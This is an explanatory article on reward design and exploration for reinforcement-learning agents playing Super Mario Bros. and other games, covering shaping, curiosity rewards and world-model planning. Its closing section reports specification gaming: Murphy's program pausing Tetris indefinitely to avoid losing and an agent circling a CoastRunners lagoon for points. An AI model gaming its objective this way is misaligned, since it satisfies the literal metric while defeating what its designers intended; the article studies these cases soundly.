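Ponnock and Ho wanted crossing the level to be worth about 49.5 points, roughly half the 100 points for winning. Their results imply that crossing was worth about 94 points, almost as much as winning. On the bare version of the level, which has no blocks or enemies, one method won nearly every episode and averaged 193.9 points. Winning accounts for about 100 of those points, and the rest can only have come from steps to the right.

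Q-learning, SARSA and Monte Carlo learning store action values in a table, while the fourth method, DQN, estimates them with a neural network. Q-learning and DQN use the same update rule. SARSA differs from Q-learning only in updating with the value of the next action the agent actually takes, instead of the best one available. Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends, then sets the value of each action to the average return that has followed it.

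On the full level with 17 enemies, Monte Carlo won 94.9% of its episodes, Q-learning 86.5%, SARSA 84.4% and DQN 76.4%. Each figure is an average over the last 500 episodes of five 10,000-episode training runs.

Part of DQN's deficit may come from how Ponnock and Ho measured it. They counted wins during training, when DQN still took random actions 5% of the time and the other agents 1%. Crossing the level takes about 200 steps, so DQN took about ten random actions per crossing and the others about two. A random action next to an enemy can be fatal. Testing the agents without random actions would show how much of the gap remains.

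Ponnock and Ho offer a different explanation. DQN stomped on 1.38 enemies per episode and Monte Carlo on 3.28, and they think the network learned to avoid every enemy. That is reasonable under this reward, because a stomp earns 5 points and a fatal mistake loses 50. Trying to stomp is worthwhile only if it fails less than one time in eleven, and the failure rate must be lower still when the points lost from the rest of the level are included.

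The bare version shows most clearly that a reward can't be judged apart from the learning method. All three tabular methods won at least 98.8% of their episodes there, while DQN won 10.6% with the same reward. The reward therefore contained enough information to learn from, but DQN failed to use it. DQN did better on the level with blocks, which added both rewards and input. Testing it with visible blocks that gave no reward would show how much each addition contributed to the improvement.

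### Why the best score and the most wins can come apart

In the Stanford project, the highest score and the highest completion rate came from different settings. This can easily happen when the score is based mostly on distance, because failed attempts earn points too.

If a level is worth 3,090 points for distance, dying loses 15 points, and the clock is ignored, an agent that always dies nine tenths of the way through would score 2,766. An agent that finishes four times out of five and dies a quarter of the way through on the fifth would average about 2,624. The first agent scores higher even though it never finishes. A flag bonus would have to exceed about 178 points to put the second agent ahead, so a bonus of 100 wouldn't be enough.

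*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a comparison of agents trained with different rewards. It plots their returns on five Mario test environments. Each return is the sum of the standard rewards for distance, time and death, so the plot doesn't show how often the agents finished.

Ponnock and Ho's results show the same split, for a different reason. They say Monte Carlo learning found a higher-return strategy than Q-learning because it hit more blocks on the way to the flag. But the two averaged nearly the same return on the full level, 173.9 points for Monte Carlo and 173.3 for Q-learning, even though Monte Carlo won about eight more episodes in every hundred. A win is worth at least 150 points more than a death, so the extra wins should have raised Monte Carlo's average by about 12 points. With another 6 points from the extra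 blocks and about 2 lost on stomps, its average should have been about 16 points higher than Q-learning's.

Monte Carlo must have lost some 16 points elsewhere, and the only other entry in the table is the penalty for standing still. At a tenth of a point per step, that is about 160 extra idle steps per episode. The gap was similar on the bare level, where Monte Carlo won 99.1% of its episodes but scored almost 17 points less than SARSA. It seems to have learned a safe but slow way through. Monte Carlo and Q-learning scored about the same, so comparing them by score would not show that Q-learning failed almost three times as often.

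### Whether shaping matters less with more computing

An agent that trains for long enough might find the goal without shaped rewards to guide it. No published Mario experiment compares shaped and unshaped rewards over long training, but a recent experiment on the online strategy game Generals.io does. In this game, two players spread armies over a grid, see only the area near their own territory, and try to capture each other's general.

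Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight agents with PPO by having each play against itself. Four received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other four also received a potential-based shaping reward, the kind covered by Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem. The potential rose with the agent's share of armies and land and was zero at the end of the game.

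The shaped agents were behind the unshaped agents on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training. After 24 hours, or about 5,000 rounds, they led by 149 Elo points and won 75% of their direct games against the unshaped agents. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 93 points and they won 65% of those games.

Straka and colleagues paired each shaped agent with the unshaped agent that started from the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. At 48 hours, two of the four pairs were nearly level, with differences of +2 and −1 points, but in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. With four pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead is roughly −80 to +270 points, which includes both zero and the 149-point average lead at 24 hours.

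Straka and colleagues' final agent is the strongest evidence that shaping isn't necessary. It trained for seven days on four processors with only the reward for winning and losing. It came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings on the public ladder and beat one of the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67. They did not train a shaped agent at that scale, so nobody knows whether shaping would have made the final agent better or just quicker to train.

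Straka and colleagues also made early training easier for the final agent and the eight agents in the comparison. An untrained agent on a full-sized map hardly ever captures the opposing general by chance, so they started training with the two generals only two to six cells apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. In Mario, the equivalent would be to begin training a few steps from the flag and move the starting point back. The designer would still be using knowledge of the goal, but to choose the starting positions rather than to change the reward.

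Results from an earlier Generals.io agent suggest the opposite. Straka and Schmid, who had much less computing power, found that their shaped agent won 71.9% of its games against an unshaped one, which had settled into an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit.

The Generals.io result may not carry over to the usual Mario reward. In that comparison, both rewards have the same best policies because the shaping terms cancel over a game. With enough training, the two groups should end up playing equally well, so the lead should shrink. The distance reward in Mario doesn't cancel in this way, so it changes which policies are best. The theorem also doesn't cover the 16-tile checkpoints that Arimura and colleagues use instead of distance. Longer training should bring an agent closer to the best policy for its reward, even if that policy is to run in circles through a castle.

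Shaping that satisfies the theorem can still harm training, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a method for keeping agents within safety rules while they learn, tests two forms of potential-based shaping in a small grid world. With the paper's own method, one form made learning slightly less stable and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy, while the other made learning more stable and led to the best policy. With a different learning algorithm, both forms made the agent collapse into the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward.

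### How much a few runs can settle

Ponnock and Ho's second experiment gives an idea of how much luck affects training. They cut level 1-1 into six segments and rearranged them without changing the reward or the contents of each segment. Monte Carlo learning won 94.7% of its episodes with the segments in their original order, but 48.5% in reverse order, which put the final staircase first and a crowd of nine Goombas soon after.

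The ten runs in reverse order varied widely around that average. Four won less than 10% of their episodes, while others learned the level. Ponnock and Ho's explanation is that an agent that meets the hardest parts first dies early again and again, and has almost stopped exploring by the time it might make progress. DQN won 76% or 77% of its episodes in every arrangement. They attribute this to its replay buffer, which mixes old and new experience.

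If four runs in ten fail, an experimenter who trains only five agents has an 8% chance of seeing no failures. Ten successful runs in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a quarter. Ponnock and Ho describe the original order as the only one without a complete failure, based on ten successful runs. But their ten random orders produced one failure in 50 runs, so nine of those orders had none either.

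The more the results vary between runs, the larger a difference must be for five runs to detect it. DQN's win rates on the full level had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. If two rewards were tested on five runs each, their win rates would have to differ by about 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. On the reversed level, where the standard deviation was 40 points, they would have to differ by almost 60.

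By that standard, the jump in DQN's win rate from 10.6% to 93.4% is certainly real, whatever caused it. Folkers's two safety rewards can't be ranked, because the runs varied too much and none of the agents learned the game. Tuning adds uncertainty that more runs don't remove. An agent may do badly because its reward is poor or because its learning rate doesn't suit that reward, and a student whose runs each take a day can't try many combinations.

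Small experiments are better at showing that a reward can go wrong than at ranking two rewards that both work. Kimura and colleagues did not need a large sample to see that their first learned reward function rewarded Mario for standing still, because they could trace this reward to an empty screen and remove it with a threshold. A ranking requires many more runs, and also more than one level, because level 1-1 has no forked castle paths and gives an agent little reason to turn back.

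## Exploration when the reward is sparse or absent

Nearly all the agents in those comparisons earned a reward for moving right, so they could learn long before they first saw the flag. One of the two main remedies for sparse rewards is curiosity, an intrinsic reward for meeting things the agent can't yet predict. The other is to save promising positions and restart from them, so the agent doesn't have to reach them by luck again.

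Almost all the work on Mario uses curiosity, usually with no reward from the game, so it tests how much of the goal a designer can leave out of the reward.

### Prediction error as a reward

The simplest curious agent would predict the next screen and earn a reward equal to its error, so it would get little reward from familiar scenes and much more from new ones. But some details of a picture are both unpredictable and irrelevant. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent watching a tree would keep collecting reward forever. They instead have the agent predict a compressed description of the screen that omits such details.

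A network turns each screen *s* into 288 numbers, its features, written ϕ(s). To learn which details are worth keeping, a second network called the inverse model receives the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them:

â = g(ϕ(s), ϕ(s′))

Training adjusts both networks to improve the guess about which button was pressed. The features come to include Mario's height and speed because these help identify the button, while nothing in the training keeps irrelevant details such as the shimmer of a coin block.

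A third network, the forward model, then predicts the features of the next screen from the present features and the action:

ϕ̂(s′) = f(ϕ(s), a)

The reward is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones, with a constant η that sets the scale:

r = (η / 2) · ‖ϕ̂(s′) − ϕ(s′)‖²

Suppose there are only two features and η is 1. When Mario first jumps onto a pipe, the forward model predicts (2, 3), but the real features are (3, 1). The errors are 1 and 2, their squares add up to 5, and the agent's reward is half that, 2.5. After many such jumps the prediction is (2.9, 1.2). The squares now add up to 0.05, so the reward for the same jump falls to 0.025, a hundredth of what it was, and the agent has to find something else to earn a larger reward.

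All three networks train alongside the policy. The program minimises

−λ · (expected return) + (1 − β) · L_I + β · L_F

where L_I measures how badly the inverse model guesses and L_F is half the squared error of the forward model. Pathak and colleagues set β to 0.2, so the inverse model's errors count four times as much as the forward model's. The policy seeks out prediction errors while the forward model removes them. The inverse model also guards against a shortcut. If the features only had to be easy to predict, the network could give every screen the same ones, and the error would be zero everywhere.

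The clearest evidence that a curiosity reward helps when the game's own reward is sparse comes from a maze in the game Doom, where the agent earned 1 point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the vest was about 270 steps away, A3C, the algorithm Kimura and colleagues also used, never found it without curiosity and always found it with curiosity. At about 350 steps, the agent with curiosity learned the task in 66% of runs, while plain A3C and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. Pathak and colleagues also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the goal, so the benefit didn't come simply from adding noise to the reward.

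### Mario with no reward from the game

With only the curiosity reward, the agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level in Mario. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, though it received no explicit reward for doing either. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the game, so it has to survive to reach anything new.

The curiosity-driven agent could not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level. Crossing it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. If the agent never lands on the far side, it never collects the reward for the new scenery there, so the curiosity reward gives it no more incentive to attempt the jump than to take other actions that end in death. The sparse-reward problem recurs here on a smaller scale because a curiosity reward is dense only in places the agent can already reach.

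*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented eight intrinsic rewards and listed the share of episodes in which agents trained with each one solved the task. For Pathak and colleagues' method on Mario, it gives 30% as both the original result and its own. But the original 30% was the share of the level that the agent crossed, so the two numbers probably measure different things and their agreement isn't a replication.

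### Removing the signal that the episode has ended

An agent trained without game reward may still learn about the goal from the signal that an episode has ended. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that earlier experiments overlooked this.

Prediction error is never negative, so an agent rewarded for it can earn more just by making the episode last longer. The same was true of the first reward that Kimura and colleagues tried. In the Atari game Breakout, where a player scores by keeping a ball in play, a reward of 1 per step alive is enough for an agent to get a high score.

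Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal, so the return continues through death into the next attempt. Death becomes one more change of screen, "to be avoided only if it is boring". It usually is, because it sends Mario back to the start of the game, which the forward model has already trained on many times.

Suppose the familiar opening earns 0.01 points per decision and the new ground ahead earns 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, those streams are worth 1 point and 10 points, so the agent loses about 9 points by dying. This loss depends entirely on the difference in novelty. If Mario stands at a wall the agent has never cleared, and that scene has become as predictable as the opening, the agent loses almost nothing by dying. An agent that did receive the end-of-episode signal would prefer to wait at the wall, since waiting would be worth 1 point and dying would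 be worth 0.

Burda and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on 128 copies of Mario at once, without game reward or the end-of-episode signal. With about a hundred times as much training as in the 2017 experiments, the agent passed several levels. When they increased the number of copies to 2,048, it reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Burda and colleagues compared the runs with 128 and 2,048 games at the same number of network updates, by which point the larger run had played 16 times as much Mario. They say they were not testing how efficiently the agent used its experience. The result does show that the earlier limit of about a third of one level came from the training rather than from curiosity itself. The eleven levels the agent reached may not have been consecutive, since it may have used warp zones.

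The 2019 replication whose agent failed in the looping castles 4-4 and 8-4 trained a new agent on each of 14 levels, for up to 350 hours of play per level. Eight of the agents reached the end of their level at least once. They passed 1-1, 1-2 and 4-1 consistently, but 2-2 and 2-4 only rarely.

The six failures had different causes. On 1-3 the agent covered most of the level, and the replication's author suspected that unfamiliar scenery near the end confused it. Level 2-3 has a long bridge where flying fish appear at random. Level 8-1 has a gap that needs a very long and precise jump. On 8-3 the agent often died to Bullet Bills and Hammer Bros, two of the harder enemies. The other two failures were on the looping castle levels, one of which, 8-4, also has an underwater stretch.

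Each action in the replication lasted 12 frames, so a full jump took only two to four consecutive decisions. This may partly explain why its agent finished level 1-1 while the original agent stopped at a pit. The replication ran only eight games in parallel, which its author blames for the gap between its results and those of Burda and colleagues.

Two of the agent's reported habits follow directly from the reward. The agent kept switching between walking and sprinting because the change in speed made the next screen harder to predict. It also didn't finish a level reliably after completing it for the first time, because the reward included no bonus for reaching the flag and the route there became less surprising each time the agent took it.

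### What carries over to the next level

Pathak and colleagues took the agent trained on the first level and tested it on the next two, first without further training ("as is") and then after more training on the new level ("fine-tuned"). For comparison, they also trained agents from scratch on those levels. All training used curiosity alone. The last three columns give the percentage of attempts that got further than the stated distance.

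| Level | Agent | Training on this level | Mean distance | Past 200 | Past 400 | Past 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from scratch | 1.5 million | 711 ± 59.3 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 35.8 ± 4.5 |
| 2 | as is | none | 31.9 ± 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | fine-tuned | 1.5 million | 466 ± 37.9 | 64.2 ± 5.6 | 63.6 ± 6.6 | 42.6 ± 6.1 |
| 2 | from scratch | 1.5 million | 399.7 ± 22.5 | 88.2 ± 3.3 | 33.2 ± 7.1 | 14.9 ± 4.4 |
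| 2 | from scratch | 3.5 million | 455.5 ± 33.4 | 69.6 ± 5.7 | 51.9 ± 5.7 | 28.1 ± 5.4 |
| 3 | as is | none | 319.3 ± 9.7 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 8.4 ± 2.8 | 0 |
| 3 | fine-tuned | 1.5 million | 97.5 ± 17.4 | 1.5 ± 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | from scratch | 1.5 million | 11.8 ± 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | from scratch | 5.0 million | 42.2 ± 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the figures for level 1, more attempts got past 600 than past 400, which is impossible if both percentages describe the same attempts. The mean of 711 also obscures a split, since half the attempts ended within 200 and the other half must therefore have averaged more than 1,200.

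On level 2, the fine-tuned agent got past a distance of 600 nearly three times as often as an agent trained from scratch on that level for the same time. Pathak and colleagues report that it also beat an agent trained from scratch for 3.5 million iterations, although the fine-tuned agent had trained for only 3 million across both levels. Its lead over that agent in mean distance is 10.5, far smaller than the standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Its lead in attempts past 600 is larger but still not conclusive.

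The third level gives the strongest evidence of transfer. The agent trained on level 1 averaged 319 there before any training on that level, while an agent trained there from scratch for 5 million iterations averaged 42. The strangest result in the table is that fine-tuning the level 1 agent then reduced its average on the third level by more than two thirds.

Pathak and colleagues attribute the drop to a "curiosity blockade". The agent met an obstacle it couldn't cross and already knew the ground leading up to it, so almost nothing it did earned a reward. Training kept updating the network with hardly any signal about which actions were good, and the policy gradually got worse. They compare this to boredom. An agent rewarded for distance would also get stuck there, but it would still earn points for running up to the obstacle, which would preserve its ability to get that far.

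This decline in performance may be general. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) ran agents on Mario for longer in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. Performance eventually fell in all three runs of an agent that used Pathak and colleagues' features and in two of three runs of an agent that predicted pixels. They presume that an agent has no further reason to return to a level once it has explored much of it.

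Burda and colleagues repeated the transfer test by fine-tuning agents from level 1-1 on levels 1-2 and 1-3. They compared features learned by the inverse model with random features, the output of an untrained network. Both kinds transferred well to 1-2. Only the learned features helped on 1-3, and they helped less than on 1-2.

Both groups explain their results partly by colour, but they disagree about which level looks like the first. Pathak and colleagues describe level 2 as a night world and level 3 as a sunlit one. Burda and colleagues say that 1-2 has the same blue daytime background as 1-1 and that 1-3 is dark. In the original game, 1-2 is underground against a black background and 1-3 is in the open under a blue sky, so Pathak and colleagues' description is closer to correct.

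The mix-up weakens the colour explanation. Going by level number, fine-tuning worked better on the second level than on the third in both studies. If the numbers are right, the agents adapted more easily to the level that looked less like 1-1. A simpler explanation is that 1-3 is hard. The agent in the 2019 replication never finished it, and the PPO project that completed 29 levels took more than 70 attempts to find a learning rate that worked there. Colour is still a plausible reason why Pathak and colleagues' agent failed immediately on level 2 without further training, since it recovered after some training.

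### Whether Mario needs curiosity

A curious agent makes progress in Mario because new scenery lies to the right and death returns the agent to scenery it has already seen. Other measures of novelty lead to the same behaviour.

*Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019) computes the reward from the motion between successive frames, and its agent found high-scoring parts of Mario more often than the comparison agents. In *GAN-based Intrinsic Exploration For Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent with no game reward learned to keep moving right until the episode ended, because moving up and down showed it nothing new.

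Burda and colleagues think this is common in games that people design, because designers lead players through a series of new challenges, so seeking novelty and playing well tend to coincide. A curiosity-driven agent using the inverse model's features scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games, but in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse. Curiosity is therefore also a proxy. The curiosity reward has no term for distance, but it works in Mario largely because novelty and distance go together.

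One study suggests that simply rewarding a Mario agent for distance works as well as adding intrinsic rewards. In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) ran a one-off test on the first level to compare their method with that of Pathak and colleagues. IMPALA, a standard algorithm, trained on the game's own reward without curiosity and learned about as good a policy as the agents with intrinsic rewards after only a million frames. Raileanu and Rocktäschel concluded that the level may be easier than researchers had believed.

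They then gave agents both rewards. The agent with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity learned more slowly than the others and performed worse at the end of training. Each method was run five times, so the result does not come from a single run, but it covers only one level.

The likely reason is that adding a surprise bonus changes what the agent is trained to maximize. An agent rewarded for both surprise and distance will give up some distance for surprise, much as the agent in the replication kept changing speed. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes more generally that a lasting bonus can pull the policy away from the best one. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same here, because prediction error isn't the difference between two fixed potentials. A common precaution is to reduce the bonus's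 weight during training, as Yuan and colleagues do in their formula.

Curiosity can still help when the reward is sparse. In a nine-room maze with a single point at the goal, PPO alone never found the goal in Burda and colleagues' trials, but with curiosity it typically learned to reach it every time. A curiosity bonus also improved scores in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards. The Mario experiments used either the distance reward or no game reward, so they don't show whether curiosity would help an agent rewarded only for reaching the flag.

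RIDE's own reward avoids the fading problem. It pays for the change in the features from one screen to the next, whether or not the agent could have predicted it:

r = ‖ϕ(s′) − ϕ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. Without that divisor, the trained agent went back and forth between two states whose features were far apart. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also did not use the reward to train the features, because training could then raise the reward by moving the features of different screens apart without changing the agent's behavior.

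The main tests of RIDE used mazes that changed in every episode. In a fixed maze with ten rooms and no reward for reaching the goal, an agent with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward reached the sixth room. When the maze changed each time, it reached only the second, while the RIDE agent explored all ten. Mario levels are the same in every episode, so success in them may overstate how well curiosity-driven agents explore environments that vary.

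### The noisy television

Prediction error has a well-known weakness as a reward. If the maze contains a television that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button, the agent can keep earning reward by pressing it, because it can never learn to predict the next picture.

If a feature is 0 for one picture and 1 for another, and each appears half the time, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. With η = 1, every press earns a reward of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, no matter how long the agent has been watching. The reward for anything learnable falls towards zero, so the television eventually becomes the agent's best source of reward.

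The features that Pathak and colleagues used protect against noise that the agent doesn't control. Their Doom agent still solved its maze when white noise covered 40% of the picture. But the features don't protect against a television whose channel the agent can change with a button, because the changing picture helps the inverse model identify the button. When Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training. They built the maze test because they hadn't seen this effect in their game experiments.

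Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested whether unpredictable images would distract curious agents from exploring Mario, a failure known as the noisy-TV problem. They added an action that replaced the next frame with a randomly chosen small photograph, repeated to fill the screen. The photographs distracted both agents that predicted pixels and agents that predicted the inverse model's features. They also distracted an agent trained by random network distillation, which gives reward for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. This reward should shrink as a picture becomes familiar, but there were too many new photographs for that to happen.

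Their own agent predicts both the next picture and the unavoidable uncertainty in that prediction. The reward is the squared error minus a weight times the predicted variance. In the example of the two pictures, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so each press gives a reward of 0 with a weight of 1, and −0.25 with the weight of 2 that they used in Mario.

This agent escaped the television, but when there was no television, the agents using the inverse model's features or random network distillation explored better. The method also depends on the network's estimate of the variance, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn can be unreliable in places the agent has never seen.

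They also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes. When the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks are in new, random places. An agent with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward went in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it couldn't predict. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose while the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. With the new reward, the agent covered more of the maze but scored less, so ranking the two agents by game score would have given the wrong order for exploration.

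A more direct solution is to reward the improvement in a prediction instead of its error. Pathak and colleagues (2017) knew of this idea but had no practical way to compute the improvement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) trains a separate network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest update. The reward is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current error. If practice halves the error in predicting a jump, from 0.04 to 0.02, the agent earns about 0.69. If the error for the television stays at 0.25, the agent earns nothing.

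Hou and colleagues tested this agent on handwritten digits, a 3D maze and Atari games. It explored more of the maze and scored higher in the Atari games than the agents they compared it with. They did not test it on Mario, and they describe reliable exploration near a noisy television as an open problem.

### Returning to saved positions

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that point, explores from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. Once it has found a good sequence of actions, it trains a network to reproduce the result reliably. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that most agents scored little or nothing, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best.

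In Mario, saving progress makes it easier for random play to reach a distant reward. With two actions to choose from, random play produces a full jump about once in 128 tries. If Mario must make three such jumps in a row to reach the next reward, a program that starts from the beginning each time needs about 2.1 million tries, while one that saves its position after each jump needs about 384. Accounting for the timing of the jumps would make both numbers larger and the gap wider.

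Work of this kind relies on assumptions that Raileanu and Rocktäschel criticise. The game must be deterministic or let the program return to earlier states, and there must be an easy way to tell whether two states are alike. An emulator meets the first condition because it can save and reload states, but a robot can't return to an earlier state this way.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026), which studies Game Boy games, also reuses what earlier exploration found. It rewards an agent for reaching screens unlike those in its memory and trains several generations of agents in turn. Each generation tries a range of settings, and its highest-reward runs fill the memories of the next. The aim is to find interesting stretches of play, because curiosity alone doesn't get the agent through these games.

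### A model that predicts Mario but can't play it

All these curious agents contain a model that predicts the game, but they use it only to compute a reward. An agent could instead plan with the model, trying out button presses there before making them in the game. It would need a picture of the situation it should reach rather than a reward formula.

*LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a personal project, trained such a model on 737,134 frames from 280 episodes across all 32 levels. One network turns each frame into 192 numbers, and another predicts the next frame's numbers from the previous frames and the buttons pressed. An extra term in the training loss keeps the numbers varied, so that the first network doesn't give every frame the same ones. To reach a goal, the planner searches for button presses whose predicted numbers are close to those of the goal image.

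The model did well on the tests Bai first thought mattered. On held-out episodes, it predicted five steps ahead better than strong simple baselines, and its predictions used the actions. When the goal image showed a nearby place, the planner brought Mario to within two and five pixels of the targets, but with a goal further into the level, Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle.

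The prediction test covered a much shorter time than the task. It lasted five steps of five frames each, and those 25 frames are less than half of the 53 that a full standing jump takes. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a model can follow one jump from take-off to landing.

Closeness to the goal picture is also a poor guide to progress. *Commute-Time World Models*, by Hauri, Buttaroni and colleagues, gives the example of two points on either side of a wall, which are next to each other on the map but a long way apart on foot. A planner that reduces the distance to the goal picture can therefore head for the wall and stay there. In Mario, that would mean standing against a pipe instead of stepping back to take a run at it. Their model learns descriptions in which distance reflects travel time. On several goal-reaching tasks, it matched or beat the design that Bai had reproduced.

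The goal picture is thus another proxy, and like the distance reward, it can favour a position from which there is no way forward. But an agent trained on distance that clears the pipe once learns from the reward it earns past the pipe, while Bai's planner learns nothing from an attempt.

Other groups are working on longer plans. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, use one model to propose reachable intermediate states and another to find the actions that lead from each to the next. They report a 135% improvement over planning with a single model. Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, trains the model to suggest likely actions as well as predict their results. This raised success on long tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. These tests involved navigation and handling objects, not Mario.

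## Exploits that game-playing agents have found

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that tries out button presses in the game itself, rather than in a learned model of it as Bai's planner did. Murphy presented it at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, but the program is real, and some of its behaviour has become a stock example of specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna's group at DeepMind had collected around 60 examples from games, robots and simulations.

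### A program that reads Mario's memory

Murphy's program reads the console's 2,048 bytes of memory instead of the screen. It doesn't train a neural network, but searches for button presses that make certain bytes go up. To choose the bytes, Murphy recorded a short stretch of human play and assumed that winning always means some number is rising, such as Mario's position, the score or the level.

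A single byte is often not enough to track progress. For example, the level number falls from 4 to 1 when Mario goes from World 1-4 to World 2-1. The program therefore compares several bytes in order, which is called a lexicographic ordering. World 2-1 ranks above World 1-4 because its first number is larger, and the second number matters only when the first ones are equal. The program finds many such orderings in the recording and gives each a weight. To calculate the weight, it uses the ordering to rank every moment of the recording from 0 to 1, then subtracts the rank at the start from the rank at the end.

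For a long time, Murphy's code weighted each ordering by its final value without subtracting its starting value. An ordering that fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over the recording should have had no weight, since the program sets negative weights to zero. Instead it got 0.5, more than an ordering that rose from 0 to 0.4. The program was therefore guided partly by numbers that had fallen while Murphy was playing well. He noticed the mistake only while writing the paper, after spending much time tuning the search, and calls the improvement from fixing it "a huge breakthrough".

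To play, the program keeps 40 candidate sequences of future button presses, each up to 800 frames long. It runs the first ten frames of each candidate in the emulator, follows them with each of the candidate sequences, and scores the results. It then restores the saved game, plays the best ten frames, and repeats. An hour of computing yields about 16 seconds of play.

Murphy's program finished level 1-1 every time, but level 1-2 took him about six weekends. Early versions jumped onto a ledge with four coins, because coins raise the score and many of the orderings the program used to measure progress include the score. The ledge is a dead end, and Mario has to turn back and drop down among the enemies to continue. Instead he jumped against the wall until time ran out. Small bugs in the game let the screen scroll a little while Mario gets nowhere, and the frame counter and the position in the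 music advance whatever he does, so the program still measured slow progress. Murphy added a routine that revises recent button presses, but it did not help. Once the weights were right, Mario took the coins and jumped back down almost at once.

Mario then finished 1-2 and immediately jumped into the first pit of 1-3. Murphy believes that this was the best future the program had found. Dying set Mario back by only one screen, the orderings didn't include the number of lives, and the other candidate futures were probably making little progress.

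The program also found a bug that helped it. In one run Mario bounced off a Goomba straight up into the feet of another, which would normally hurt him. But he had just started to fall, and the game counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even when the enemy is above him. The extra bounce carried him onto a platform he would otherwise have missed.

Murphy ran the same program, with the same settings, on other games. In Tetris, where the player packs falling pieces into complete rows, placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a row. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it that way. It could pause because the recording included the start button, which Murphy had used to get through the menus.

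Pausing was more useful in Bubble Bobble. On its last life, the program paused for about a thousand frames, using up bad candidates until a good one turned up by chance. It then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy considered banning the start button but disliked the idea because the program was meant to work without knowledge of any particular game.

### How few exploits Mario itself has produced

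The stomp from below is the clearest documented case of an automatic player exploiting a bug in Super Mario Bros, but it was found by a search program, not an agent trained on the screen. Kimura and colleagues' reward for standing still is a documented flaw in reward design. The possibility of running endless laps through castles for points comes from a calculation, and nobody seems to have published an agent that does this. DeepMind's collection, in a version from the early 2020s, includes Murphy's Tetris and Bubble Bobble cases but nothing from Super Mario Bros.

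Players have long known how to use a bug to reach "World −1", which Murphy explains is really World 36, displayed wrongly because the game has no symbol for that number. The game has no data for this world, so it builds it from whatever happens to be in memory. Murphy's program never reached World 36, but an ordering that compares world numbers first would rank it above World 8, the real last world, so reaching it would count as enormous progress.

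One likely reason for the shortage is that most Mario agents have little room to do anything strange. Many can only move right and jump, they play a single level, and their episode ends when they die. Another is that distance is a fairly good proxy for skill in most levels. An agent that used a bug to get further right would also be hard to distinguish from a good player by its average reward.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

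The best-known exploit in a game comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers wanted an agent to win boat races in the game CoastRunners, and they used its score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. They had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

In a boat-racing game, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average, which was more than it could have earned by completing the course normally. Anyone comparing only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

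Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, given to the agent on the way to the real goal. According to OpenAI, the agent's only reward was the game's score, with no separate reward for finishing the race. Potential-based shaping could have made a shaping reward harmless, but it can't supply a missing goal, so someone would first have to write a reward for finishing the race.

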